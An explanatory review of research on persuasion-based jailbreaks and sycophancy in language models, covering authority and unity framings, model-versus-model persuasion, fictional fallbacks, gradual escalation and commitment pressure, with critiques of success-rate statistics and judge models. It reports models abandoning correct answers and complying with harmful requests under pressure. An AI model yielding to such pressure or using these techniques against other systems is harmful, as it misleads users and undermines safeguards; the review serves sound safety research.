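More elaborate appeals to authority may work better than a bare claim of expertise. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o try to persuade another instance of itself of false facts. A message written in the voice of a scholar, with made-up support from a research institute and an academic journal, convinced the second instance that the German writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich, after a long list of arguments had failed to do so in a separate attempt. The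 list of arguments was more effective than the scholar's message for the claim that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists is Thai. Across the four models and eleven tactics tested, no tactic always worked best.

How a user challenges a correct answer can affect whether a model keeps it, even when the challenge contains no argument. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), DeepSeek kept between 56.6% and 69.1% of its correct answers, depending on which of three forms the challenge took. A multiple-choice answer also doesn't show how firmly a model disagrees. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that some models now dispute false claims in users' questions, but often indirectly or with mixed signals, and that their replies did little to correct human readers' misconceptions.

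### The speaker, the message and the listener

Changing the words of a challenge is only one way to vary persuasion. Communication researchers have long divided persuasion into a source (who speaks), a message (what they say), a channel (the medium) and a receiver (who is addressed). *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used this scheme to organise experiments on six models, varying the source, message and receiver but not the channel.

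The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and the detection of veiled hate speech. To avoid doubtful cases, Huang and colleagues kept only the 1,236 questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. They then had GPT-4o write messages arguing for the wrong answer, using the same four kinds of appeal as Xu and colleagues, and sent each model up to four of these messages in a row.

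After every message, they asked the original question again and took whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability as the model's current belief. They left this exchange out of the conversation so that one check would not influence the next. Checking this way also catches cases in which a model politely rejects the user's argument but has shifted to the user's answer.

A model's robustness is 100% minus the percentage of questions on which four messages had moved it from the right answer to the wrong one:

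| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2, hardly resisted, and 82.5% of its changes of belief came after the first persuasive message. Medicine was the weakest domain for five of the six models. GPT-4o-mini did best, though the question selection may have favored it, since questions that are easy for GPT-4o are likely to be easy for its smaller version too.

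Huang and colleagues found that the small Qwen model was on average 16.8 percentage points more robust than the large one, and suggest that larger models may be more agreeable because they get more extensive alignment training. Most of that gap comes from hate speech, where, as they acknowledge, the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. The large model was slightly more robust on general knowledge, and the small one led by only 4.4 points across the two factual domains. The result is good evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but only weak evidence that larger models are less robust.

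Changing the apparent source or tone of the message had inconsistent effects. When the persuader seemed to have a supervisor's authority, Mistral's robustness on general knowledge rose from 8.9% to 27.4%. A politer message raised Llama 3.2's from 4.3% to 23.5%. But GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 19.2 points when the researchers gave it low self-esteem through the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. An outside attacker usually can't edit those instructions, so this last result is more relevant to how an operator might weaken a model by accident.

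None of the six was a frontier model at the time, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger systems.

### Openness to correction

A model that never changed its answers would have perfect robustness in both of these studies, but a user could never correct its mistakes. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, therefore built DuET-PD, a test that measures both how well a model resists wrong arguments and how readily it accepts corrections. After its first answer, the model receives three messages that argue for a wrong answer if it was correct, or for the right answer if it was not.

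More than half of the test concerns knowledge, with difficult questions from thirteen academic and professional fields. The rest concerns safety, with questions that have one safe answer among several harmful ones. Each message asserts that a certain option is correct and usually adds an appeal, for instance to evidence, logic, experts or fear. These are the results after the third message, averaged over all types of appeal:

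| Model | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Average of nine models | 79% | 93% | 52% | 54% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that misleading persuasion reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions to 27.32%. That figure is a share of all the questions, including those the model got wrong before the persuasion. Its accuracy was 55.85% beforehand, so it kept about half of its correct answers.

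A model's rate of accepting corrections needs to be read alongside its rate of accepting false claims. On knowledge questions, Llama accepted 99% of corrections but also 97% of false claims, so it changed its answer almost every time the user disagreed, whether or not the user was right. By contrast, GPT-4o was hard to mislead on safety questions but also hard to correct. It accepted 26% of corrections, though this is a rough estimate because it got only about 70 of the questions wrong at first.

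To see how well a model tells good changes from bad, one could subtract the rate at which it gives up correct answers from the rate at which it gives up wrong ones. A model that always gives way scores zero, and so does one that never gives way. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o scores 34 points and Llama scores 2. Even a high score doesn't prove that the model evaluated the arguments, because its wrong answers are probably the ones it was least sure of, and it might abandon those more readily under any pressure.

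This possibility matters because real users often challenge an answer without knowing whether it is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, studied what happens in that case, using four small open models and a single unsupported objection. Let *a* be the share of questions a model first answers correctly, *k* the share of those answers it abandons when challenged, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge changes its accuracy by

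Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

A challenge raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of correct answers it abandons. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, began with 66.0% of its answers correct, then abandoned 13.6% of these and corrected 43.2% of the others. Its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or 5.7 points, even though it gave up some correct answers for no reason. With the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 90%, its accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points, because it would have had more correct answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

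The result also depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens instead of 1,024, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the challenge lowered its accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. Experiments that allow only short replies may therefore miss much of the benefit of reconsidering.

### From facts to refusals

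A refusal differs from a factual answer in ways that could make it easier or harder to overturn. Someone who disputes a fact may know something the model doesn't, so an uncertain model has some reason to reconsider. Insisting on a dangerous request doesn't make it any safer, though a true statement about its purpose might. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but they can't train them on every fact. Refusing also conflicts with the model's trained tendency to be helpful, whereas that tendency gives it no reason to say that Australia's capital is Sydney rather than Canberra.

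The safety questions in DuET-PD come closest to resembling a jailbreak. GPT-4o abandoned 12% of its correct answers on these questions and 51% on the knowledge questions, so its weakness in one area would have been a poor guide to the other. Part of the difference may be due to difficulty, since it initially got 85% of the safety questions right but only 56% of the knowledge questions. A model that abandoned a safe answer had only picked the wrong option in a quiz, and the test doesn't show whether it would write anything dangerous.

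A model may give up a correct answer without changing its judgement. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) read Qwen3-32B's written reasoning from the moment it first gave up a correct answer, and found that in about half of cases the reasoning still reached the right option. For example, the model correctly answered a question about where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found. When asked "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again, concluded that it had been right, and then gave a different answer. A refusal abandoned in this way would be a judgement–action gap, and better arguments about harm would do little to prevent it.

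In the simplest condition of DuET-PD, the user asserted the wrong answer three times without arguing for it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 32% of their correct answers on average, compared with 41% when the messages also cited evidence, the most effective addition. The seven smaller models abandoned 76% after bare assertion, slightly more than after any argument. Most of the apparent persuasion was a response to being contradicted. This matters for jailbreak research because the same may be true when models abandon refusals. The coin-trick experiment therefore needed a condition in which the user simply asked again.

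## How are persuasion-based jailbreaks studied, and how often do they work?

Researchers study persuasion-based jailbreaks in three main ways. Some rewrite harmful requests in many persuasive styles and count how many succeed. Others compare pairs of prompts that differ in a single persuasive detail. A third group has one language model argue with another over several messages. Published success rates range from almost zero to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from how many attempts the researchers allowed and what they counted as success.

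### Forty ways to rewrite a request

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 techniques people use to influence one another, which they grouped into 13 strategies. For example, they classed logical appeals as an information-based strategy, expert endorsements as credibility-based, and time pressure as scarcity-based. The list also includes techniques they consider unethical, such as threats and false promises.

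The researchers then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a given persuasion technique. For their first experiment, they produced 20 versions of each of 42 requests for every technique, or 33,600 prompts in all. The requests covered 14 categories of harm. The target model, also GPT-3.5, blocked the original requests, but some rewritten prompts from every category succeeded. The model was most vulnerable to requests involving fraud and illegal activity. It resisted better on hate, harassment and violence, possibly because developers have clearer definitions of toxic content to use in training.

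The well-known figure of 92% comes from a second experiment, with 50 requests. For each request, a program tried the techniques one after another, each in a new conversation, until a judge model reported a success. A full run through the 40 techniques counted as one trial, and each request got up to ten trials, or 400 attempts. Within ten trials, the program succeeded on 92% of the requests to Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94% of those to GPT-3.5. Within three trials, or 120 attempts, the success rates were 68% for Llama 2, 88% for GPT-4, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 0% for two early Claude models.

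With 400 attempts, a high success rate doesn't require any single message to be very persuasive. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.92

gives a *p* of only about 0.6%. The real chances were certainly uneven, and in the first experiment some techniques worked more than 60% of the time on some categories.

Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely, because the program stops at the first success the judge reports. A judge that misclassified 1% of refusals as compliance would report at least one success in 400 refusals 98% of the time. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only responses to which GPT-4 gave a harm score of 5 out of 5. The Claude results also suggest that false positives are rare, since 6,000 attempts per model, from three trials on 50 requests, produced none. But those replies were probably clear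 refusals, and a judge may make more errors on partly helpful answers.

The experiment is weaker as evidence that persuasion caused the successes, because Zeng and colleagues compared their prompts with other attacks, such as optimised strings, rather than with neutral rewrites of the same requests. A rewritten prompt might succeed because of the technique, because its wording is unlike anything in the safety training, or because it asks for less than the original. One of their published examples asks only for a high-level description of how a weapon works. Some techniques also add a false claim that the model can't check, such as that the user is a forensic scientist. This raises the same difficulty as the niece's birthday in the coin example.

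GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, though the gap after three trials was only 2 percentage points, or one request out of 50. Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better. The researchers tentatively link Claude's resistance to its training with AI feedback, in which a model compares some of the replies that human raters would otherwise compare.

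All these models are now several generations old. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the 40 techniques on newer models, with one attempt per prompt. Five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters complied with an average of 66% of the English prompts. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, tested only on physical harm and only in Indian languages, complied with 47% and 46%. The techniques therefore still work on small and medium-sized models, but none of the seven models tested is comparable to the strongest models of 2026.

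### Changing one detail at a time

Researchers can test whether a persuasive detail makes a difference by writing two prompts that differ only in that detail. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, which reports the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton connected with the withdrawal of Fable 5. They tested seven principles of human persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

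In the unity test, the model read a short scene in which someone asked it how to make a controlled substance. That person was the model's "sister" in one version and a stranger in the other. In the authority test, both versions included a famous scientist and a stranger, and differed only in which of them asked. In the scarcity test, one version added a sign that the system was about to restart.

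The researchers tested three reasoning models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with requests about six controlled substances. They used a control version and a persuasive version for each of seven persuasion principles, and ran 500 conversations for every combination, or 126,000 in total. The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

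This comparison is much better evidence about persuasion than a success rate without a control, because the two versions have a similar length, tone and setting, and hundreds of repetitions rule out luck as the main explanation. The unity and authority prompts also measure framing inconsistency almost directly, since the danger of the instructions doesn't depend on which character in an imaginary scene asks for them.

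| Principle | Control | Persuasive version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 points |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 points |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 points |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 points |

The seventh principle, commitment, had the largest effect, and without it the average rise would be about 12 points instead of 16.

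Compliance differed more among the control prompts than between the control and persuasive versions. It was 19% with the control for liking and 57% with the control for social proof, although the models and substances were the same. The social proof control already mentioned that university courses often discuss the topic, and the scarcity control presented the request as computer data. In the published examples, the control for commitment is just the question, which the models answered 47% of the time, more often than they answered the persuasive versions for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The experiment therefore shows that models comply more often with a request from a sister than with one from a stranger in the same scene, but not that inventing a scene works better than asking the question directly.

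Newer models often answer only in part, so Meincke and colleagues graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer, or a full answer. A partial answer named some of the ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, which a full answer included. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, writes that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of control conversations, which suggests that the published rates combine partial and full answers. If so, those rates don't show how often a user would have obtained a usable procedure.

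A judge model assigned the grades, and human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, with an agreement of ρ ≈ 0.73. Rho (ρ) usually stands for a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of grades rank the replies. A high value doesn't guarantee that the grades match. If people called half the replies refusals and the other half partial answers, while the judge called the first half partial and the second half full, the correlation would be 1 even though none of the grades matched. A judge that was too lenient in this way would inflate the rates in both conditions, so it might distort the rates more than the difference between them.

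Knowledge at Wharton describes the result as more than a doubling of the odds of compliance. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the pooled rates give an odds ratio of

(0.513 / 0.487) / (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.93,

which is slightly less than double. The description could still be right if it comes from an analysis that compares the two versions within each model and substance, because pooling dissimilar cases tends to shrink an odds ratio. Suppose persuasion raises compliance from 10% to 25% on one request and from 75% to 90% on another. The odds triple in both cases, but the average rates, 42.5% and 57.5%, give an odds ratio of only 1.83.

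The compliance rate rose by a factor of 1.45, so neither figure means that the models complied twice as often. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, in which the rate did more than double, from 33.4% to 72.1%. That study used an older model and included a much milder request, to insult the user, so reasoning isn't the only possible explanation for the smaller effect on newer models.

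The 16-point rise may not apply to other requests, because the researchers tested only borderline ones. They grouped regulated substances by type, ran a pilot test on every candidate, and drew one of each type from those that models neither always refused nor always answered. This choice makes sense, because an effect is hard to see when a model always refuses or always answers. But a small push would probably matter most for borderline requests. If a model complied with a more dangerous request 1% of the time, and persuasion multiplied the odds by the same 1.93, compliance would rise by less than one point, to 1.9%. The experiment doesn't test whether the multiplier would stay the same for such requests.

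The researchers also adapted their wording to the models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a tactic, so some cues had to be subtle. For instance, they hid the sign of an approaching restart in a long list of dull technical information. The results therefore come from English prompts that experts refined, and an ordinary user's flattery might do nothing or backfire. Meincke and Shapiro also said that a model is more likely to do something if told that people surveyed said it should, but that citing a survey of AIs makes no difference.

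### One model arguing with another

Real attempts at persuasion usually involve an exchange in which the persuader answers objections. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, reproduced this with language models on both sides. One model played a user who wanted an essay arguing against an established scientific or historical fact, and the other answered as it would in an ordinary chat. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 took both roles in every combination, including against copies of themselves. The nine pairings, each run ten times on each of six topics, produced 540 conversations of five turns each.

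The persuader received the claim it had to defend and a short outline of the conversation. If the other model refused two or three times, the persuader was supposed to ask for the same essay in the voice of a fictional character. It had to come up with its own arguments, and some went beyond the instructions. In one conversation, Opus pointed out that other AI systems handle the same request routinely. In another, it argued that readers can't evaluate a position that nobody will state.

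| Claim that the essay had to defend | Essays obtained in 90 conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is false | 53 | 59% |
| The Earth is flat | 49 | 54% |
| Humans are not causing climate change | 31 | 34% |
| Racial groups differ in innate cognitive ability | 11 | 12% |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 10 | 11% |
| The Holocaust did not happen | 1 | 1% |

Opus wrote such an essay in 51% of the conversations in which it was the target, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. When one copy of Opus tried to persuade another, it succeeded 65% of the time.

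Some attempts failed because the persuader model itself refused. Qwen's opening messages never included a request for Holocaust denial, so most of those conversations didn't test whether the target would comply. Opus and Grok included the request at the start of 55 of their 60 conversations on that topic and never obtained an essay, which suggests that refusals on this topic are firm. The persuader's strength mattered on easier topics. Against the same Qwen target, the average success rate across all six topics ranged from 10% with a small, older persuader to 40% with Opus.

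The target model's age seems to have mattered more than its size. Five persuaders obtained essays from Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, in 78% to 95% of conversations. The same persuaders succeeded in 13% to 48% of conversations with Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and smaller. A high success rate on an old model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a newer one, even from the same developer.

Opus wrote an essay in its first reply in 17% of conversations, before the persuader had a refusal to argue against, although Nogueira and colleagues describe these as essays that the models refuse to write when asked directly. Across all three target models, the share of conversations with an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 22% after the second and 26% after the third, and barely increased after that. The jump at the second turn is consistent with pressure working, but the study had no control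 in which the user simply asked again, so the effect of the arguments is unknown.

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, a similar study, tested harmful benchmark requests with and without reasoning models as attackers. When the researchers sent the requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest proportion of responses with the maximum harm score, at 4.28%. When they replaced the attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, only four of 900 responses received the maximum score. The attacker's ability evidently made a difference, since conversation alone rarely produced the most harmful responses.

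The fictional fallback makes it harder to treat the essay results as evidence of inconsistency. A model might refuse to argue in its own voice that vaccines are dangerous but agree to write a speech for a character who believes they are. Those choices could be consistent if the fictional frame makes the text less likely to mislead. The judge counted arguments in the model's own voice, fictional speeches and essays with disclaimers as successes. In at least five climate conversations between two copies of Opus, the copy that wrote the essay insisted on a note saying the essay was one-sided, but admitted that the user could delete the note. A stricter judge might have counted some of these replies as partial refusals.

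The essays are also far from dangerous assistance. Arguments for a flat Earth are easy to find and give nobody a new capability, and a teacher could reasonably set such an essay as a debating exercise. Other models often comply with this kind of request anyway. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control only 15–20% of the time. On uncontroversially harmful topics, both models almost never attempted persuasion, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did.

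One-sided texts can still do harm if people believe them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, though later corrections reversed the effect. Conversations like these may persuade people more than an essay does. The harm depends on readers believing the text and can be partly undone, whereas working instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if only one person has them. Opus wrote against evolution in all 30 conversations where it was the target on that topic but never denied the Holocaust, so its willingness to write the milder essay doesn't show how it would respond to a more serious request.

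### Differences between languages

Mondal and colleagues tested whether the same techniques work equally well in different languages. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each of their 300 harmful questions once with each of the six techniques, then translated the 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate. Averaged over the five open models, the attack success rate was 72% in Hindi, 67% in Marathi, 66% in Bengali and English, and 59% in Punjabi.

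Hindi has the highest average compliance rate of the Indian languages only because of one model, Llama-3-Nanda, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. That model complied with 68% of the Hindi prompts but only 26% of the Bengali and 23% of the Punjabi ones. Without it, Bengali would rank first, at 76%, and Hindi would rank third, at 73%, just behind Marathi.

A low success rate in a language may also mean that the model handles the language poorly. The judge finds little to count as harmful in a short or confused reply, even if the model did not refuse. When the researchers told a model to reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 69% to 82%. Punjabi speakers may therefore seem better protected partly because models work less well in Punjabi, and that protection would disappear as the models improved.

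A raw success rate reveals little about the effect of persuasion because models also comply with some plain requests. Across the four Indian languages, the persuasive versions raised compliance by 39 points for Qwen3-8B and 32 for Gemma3-4B, but by only 11 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 already complied with many of the plain requests, so persuasive wording had less room to raise compliance, and the smaller increase doesn't mean the model was harder to persuade.

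### How judges disagree

A small change in a judge's grading rule can considerably change the reported success rate. Mondal and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or a 5 as a success. Llama 3.1 complied with 65% of the Punjabi prompts by this rule. Another 25% of its responses scored 3, which meant they contained limited but usable harmful detail. Counting those as successes would have raised the rate to 90%.

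On a sample of 400 responses in the four Indian languages, the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted 73% as successes, while the human raters counted 67%. The model and the raters could have disagreed on more responses than this gap implies, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measured how much judges disagree. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. All three judges independently graded every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help), and a success required a score of at least 4 from two of them. Most disagreements were between 1 and 2, over whether a refusal acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative. These don't affect the attack success rate, since both scores count as refusals. But in several rounds that the panel didn't count as successes, relying on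 one judge could have produced an error. The judges also differed in how often they gave a 3.

A panel improves on a single judge, but it can't correct an error that most of its members share. In this experiment, each judge also graded replies from its own model, and the sample was too small to show whether judges were more lenient toward those replies.

The same limitation applies to the success rate. Owiredu-Ashley ran one conversation of up to ten rounds for each of five requests on each of three target models, and 4 of the 15 conversations succeeded. Even if one treats the 15 as a random sample of similar conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. Three of the four successes came on the first message, all with an academic or professional framing. In the conversations that failed, the models tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds, so there was no sign that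 persistence gradually weakened their refusals.

The attack success rates in these studies therefore measure quite different things:

| Study | Opportunities to succeed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 400 separate attempts per request | A harm score of 5 out of 5 |
| Mondal and colleagues | One attempt per prompt | A harm score of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Meincke and colleagues | One reply per conversation, averaged over 500 conversations | Apparently a partial or full answer |
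| Nogueira and colleagues | Five turns in one conversation | A one-sided essay at any turn, even as fiction or with a disclaimer |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Up to ten rounds in one conversation | A score of at least 4 from two of three judges |

### Why rankings of techniques conflict

Studies disagree about which kinds of persuasion work best. Zeng and colleagues found that logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective and threats among the least. In the English part of *IndicSafeEval*, misrepresentation was the most effective of six techniques, at 74%, and authority was fifth, at 65%, though authority ranked first in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Meincke and colleagues found that authority had less than half the effect of unity.

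One reason is that studies can use the same label for different messages. Mondal and colleagues define authority endorsement as a reference to experts or institutions that makes a request seem more legitimate. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the famous scientist makes the request instead of endorsing someone else's. A famous name could have no effect on a model that still complies when told that a respected institution supports the work.

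Comparing principles by success rate alone can be misleading because their baselines differ. The scarcity prompts in the table of principles obtained compliance 63% of the time and the unity prompts 45%, but scarcity added only 9 points over its control, while unity added 22. The choice between percentage points and odds can also change how the principles compare. Scarcity added slightly more points than liking, but the odds ratio was about 1.5 for both, because the same gain in points multiplies the odds by more when the starting rate is low.

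The effect of a technique also depends on the request and the model. Zeng and colleagues found that logical appeals worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern. In a more extreme case, Knowledge at Wharton reports that replacing a stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on one substance from 6% to 66%, almost three times the average rise for unity. Results also depend on scoring, since a technique that mostly produces partial answers will look strong if the judge counts them and weak if it counts only complete ones.

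Some researchers automate the search for persuasion strategies, but a strategy that works against one model may not be the best against another. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking, because the effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle. A fairer comparison would test many wordings of every technique, each with its own matched control, on the same requests and models. It would also include the bare request, so that readers could see whether persuasion worked better than simply asking.

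## How can a model's earlier answers be turned against its later refusals?

In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, commitment raised compliance more than any other principle of persuasion. The models answered a question about a regulated substance 47% of the time when asked directly, but 83% of the time when they had first answered an easier question of the same kind.

Commitment pressure is the influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones in the same conversation. For example, a newspaper's chatbot might be allowed to give hints for a prize crossword but never whole answers. A user who wants the answer to 7 across can use gradual escalation, asking for the first letter, then the second, and so on until the word is complete. In self-persuasion, the user asks the chatbot why a stuck solver might deserve the answer, then requests it once the chatbot has listed some reasons. The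 user can also point out that the chatbot already gave away 4 across and accuse it of hypocrisy for withholding 7 across.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, includes the hypocrisy charge. Prompt injection is the use of inserted text to override the instructions of an application or its user. It overlaps with jailbreaking but need not involve anything that developers trained the model to refuse. The survey has 131 categories at its finest level and places the hypocrisy charge under argument and obligation, and the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request, under commitment. This separation makes sense because a charge of hypocrisy gives a reason that one can assess, while a series of small requests may give none.

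### Consistency in people and in models

The psychology behind these techniques goes back to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Festinger proposed that people feel tension when their attitudes and actions conflict, and that they try to reduce it, for instance by changing the attitude. Someone who prefers Macs but writes an essay praising PCs may come to like PCs more. In 1967 Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explained this change without the tension. Bem argued that people often infer their attitudes from their behaviour, so the writer sees that she has praised PCs and concludes that she must like them.

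In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published a study of what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a large one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were later much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, applied these ideas to language models. They argue that a harmful request puts a model in something like dissonance, because it can't both satisfy the user and follow its safety rules. The model usually resolves this conflict by refusing. A jailbreak gets it to comply instead by changing how it sees itself (through an assigned role), changing how it sees the question (as science or fiction, for example), or adding outside pressure such as a threat.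 They use Bem's theory to explain gradual escalation. In their account, a model that has agreed to a small request sees itself as cooperative, and refusing the next request would conflict with that.

This theory fits almost every known jailbreak, which makes it hard to test. It can explain a role that works as having changed the model's view of itself, and a threat that works as having applied enough pressure, but it doesn't predict which roles or threats will fail. Bem's part is easier to apply to a language model than Festinger's because it doesn't require discomfort. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it reads, so it could use them as evidence of what sort of assistant it is supposed to be.

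### Success rates for gradual escalation

Wang and colleagues tested gradual escalation on 60 harmful questions and eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Escalation succeeded 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 5.2% for asking the questions directly. Two other automated attacks never succeeded against the two Claude models, but escalation succeeded on 68% of the questions with one and 83% with the other.

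These figures don't isolate the effect of commitment, because the researchers also used a fictional setting and tried again after refusals. They did neither when asking the bare questions. They counted answers with added warnings as successes. Their judge model, GPT-4, matched human labels on 91% of 96 test conversations and identified 99% of the real successes. Most of its errors must therefore have been failures counted as successes, so the true rate is probably somewhat lower.

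Weng and colleagues report higher success rates for a more elaborate form of escalation, which they tested on seven models. On average, they succeeded on 94% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and 91% of 80 requests from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. They allowed three attempts per request and sent an average of 16 messages for each. The newest model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

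Weng and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5 at each step, and the average rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. They take this as a sign that a model's alignment weakens during the conversation. But the requests became more harmful at every step, so a model that was equally willing to answer all of them would show the same rise.

### Do a model's own reasons persuade it?

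*Exploring Cognitive Vulnerabilities* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later study with several of the same researchers, tested self-persuasion. It draws on the psychologist Anthony Greenwald's view that persuasion depends on how the recipient processes a message rather than on the message itself. If that applied to models, reasons a model wrote itself should persuade it better than reasons from the user. With six attempts per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 84% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests across five models. The rate was 43% for Claude 3 Haiku and at least 92% for each of the others.

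The researchers then removed parts of the conversation to see how much each contributed. These are the averages for the four models other than Claude:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete conversation | 94.5% |
| Without the stage where the model supplies reasons | 85.8% |
| Without the stage that discusses the act | 86.8% |
| A single message instead of a conversation | 61.0% |

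Removing the model's own reasons lowered success by about 9 points, and removing the discussion lowered it by about 8, so the reasons seem to have contributed little more than any other preparatory step would have. Removing either stage also shortens the conversation, and the study did not test replacing the reasons with a neutral exchange of the same length.

The comparison with other attacks isn't much stronger evidence. Self-persuasion succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 73% for its closest rival, in which the attacker supplies the reasons. Most of that gap comes from Claude 3 Haiku, on which the rival never succeeded. On the other four models, the rates were 94.5% and 90.8%. Two other attacks without self-persuasion matched or beat it on Claude, at 43% and 48%.

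### The same request with and without a history

The experiment by Meincke and colleagues doesn't isolate commitment as the cause of the rise from 47% to 83%. They built their other comparisons around a single persuasive detail, but in their published example of commitment, the control is just the final question, while the persuasive version also has an earlier question and a full answer to it. The two versions therefore differ in length, in the information they contain, and in whether the model has already helped with something similar. Any of these could have contributed to the rise.

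In the published example of the reciprocity condition, the user claims to provide instructions for the same easier substance and then asks the same final question. Models complied far less often in this condition than in the commitment condition. If the messages really contained the instructions, this suggests that having related information in the conversation isn't enough to produce the effect, and that it matters that the information appears as the model's own answer. The comparison is rough, because the reciprocity prompts also mention a favour, which may have made the models suspicious.

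A direct test requires sending the same final request with and without the earlier conversation. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with seven models, using 1,000 requests about illegal activities and 500 for offensive content. Their success rates were:

| Model | Illegal activities: request alone | Illegal activities: with history | Offensive content: request alone | Offensive content: with history |
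|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
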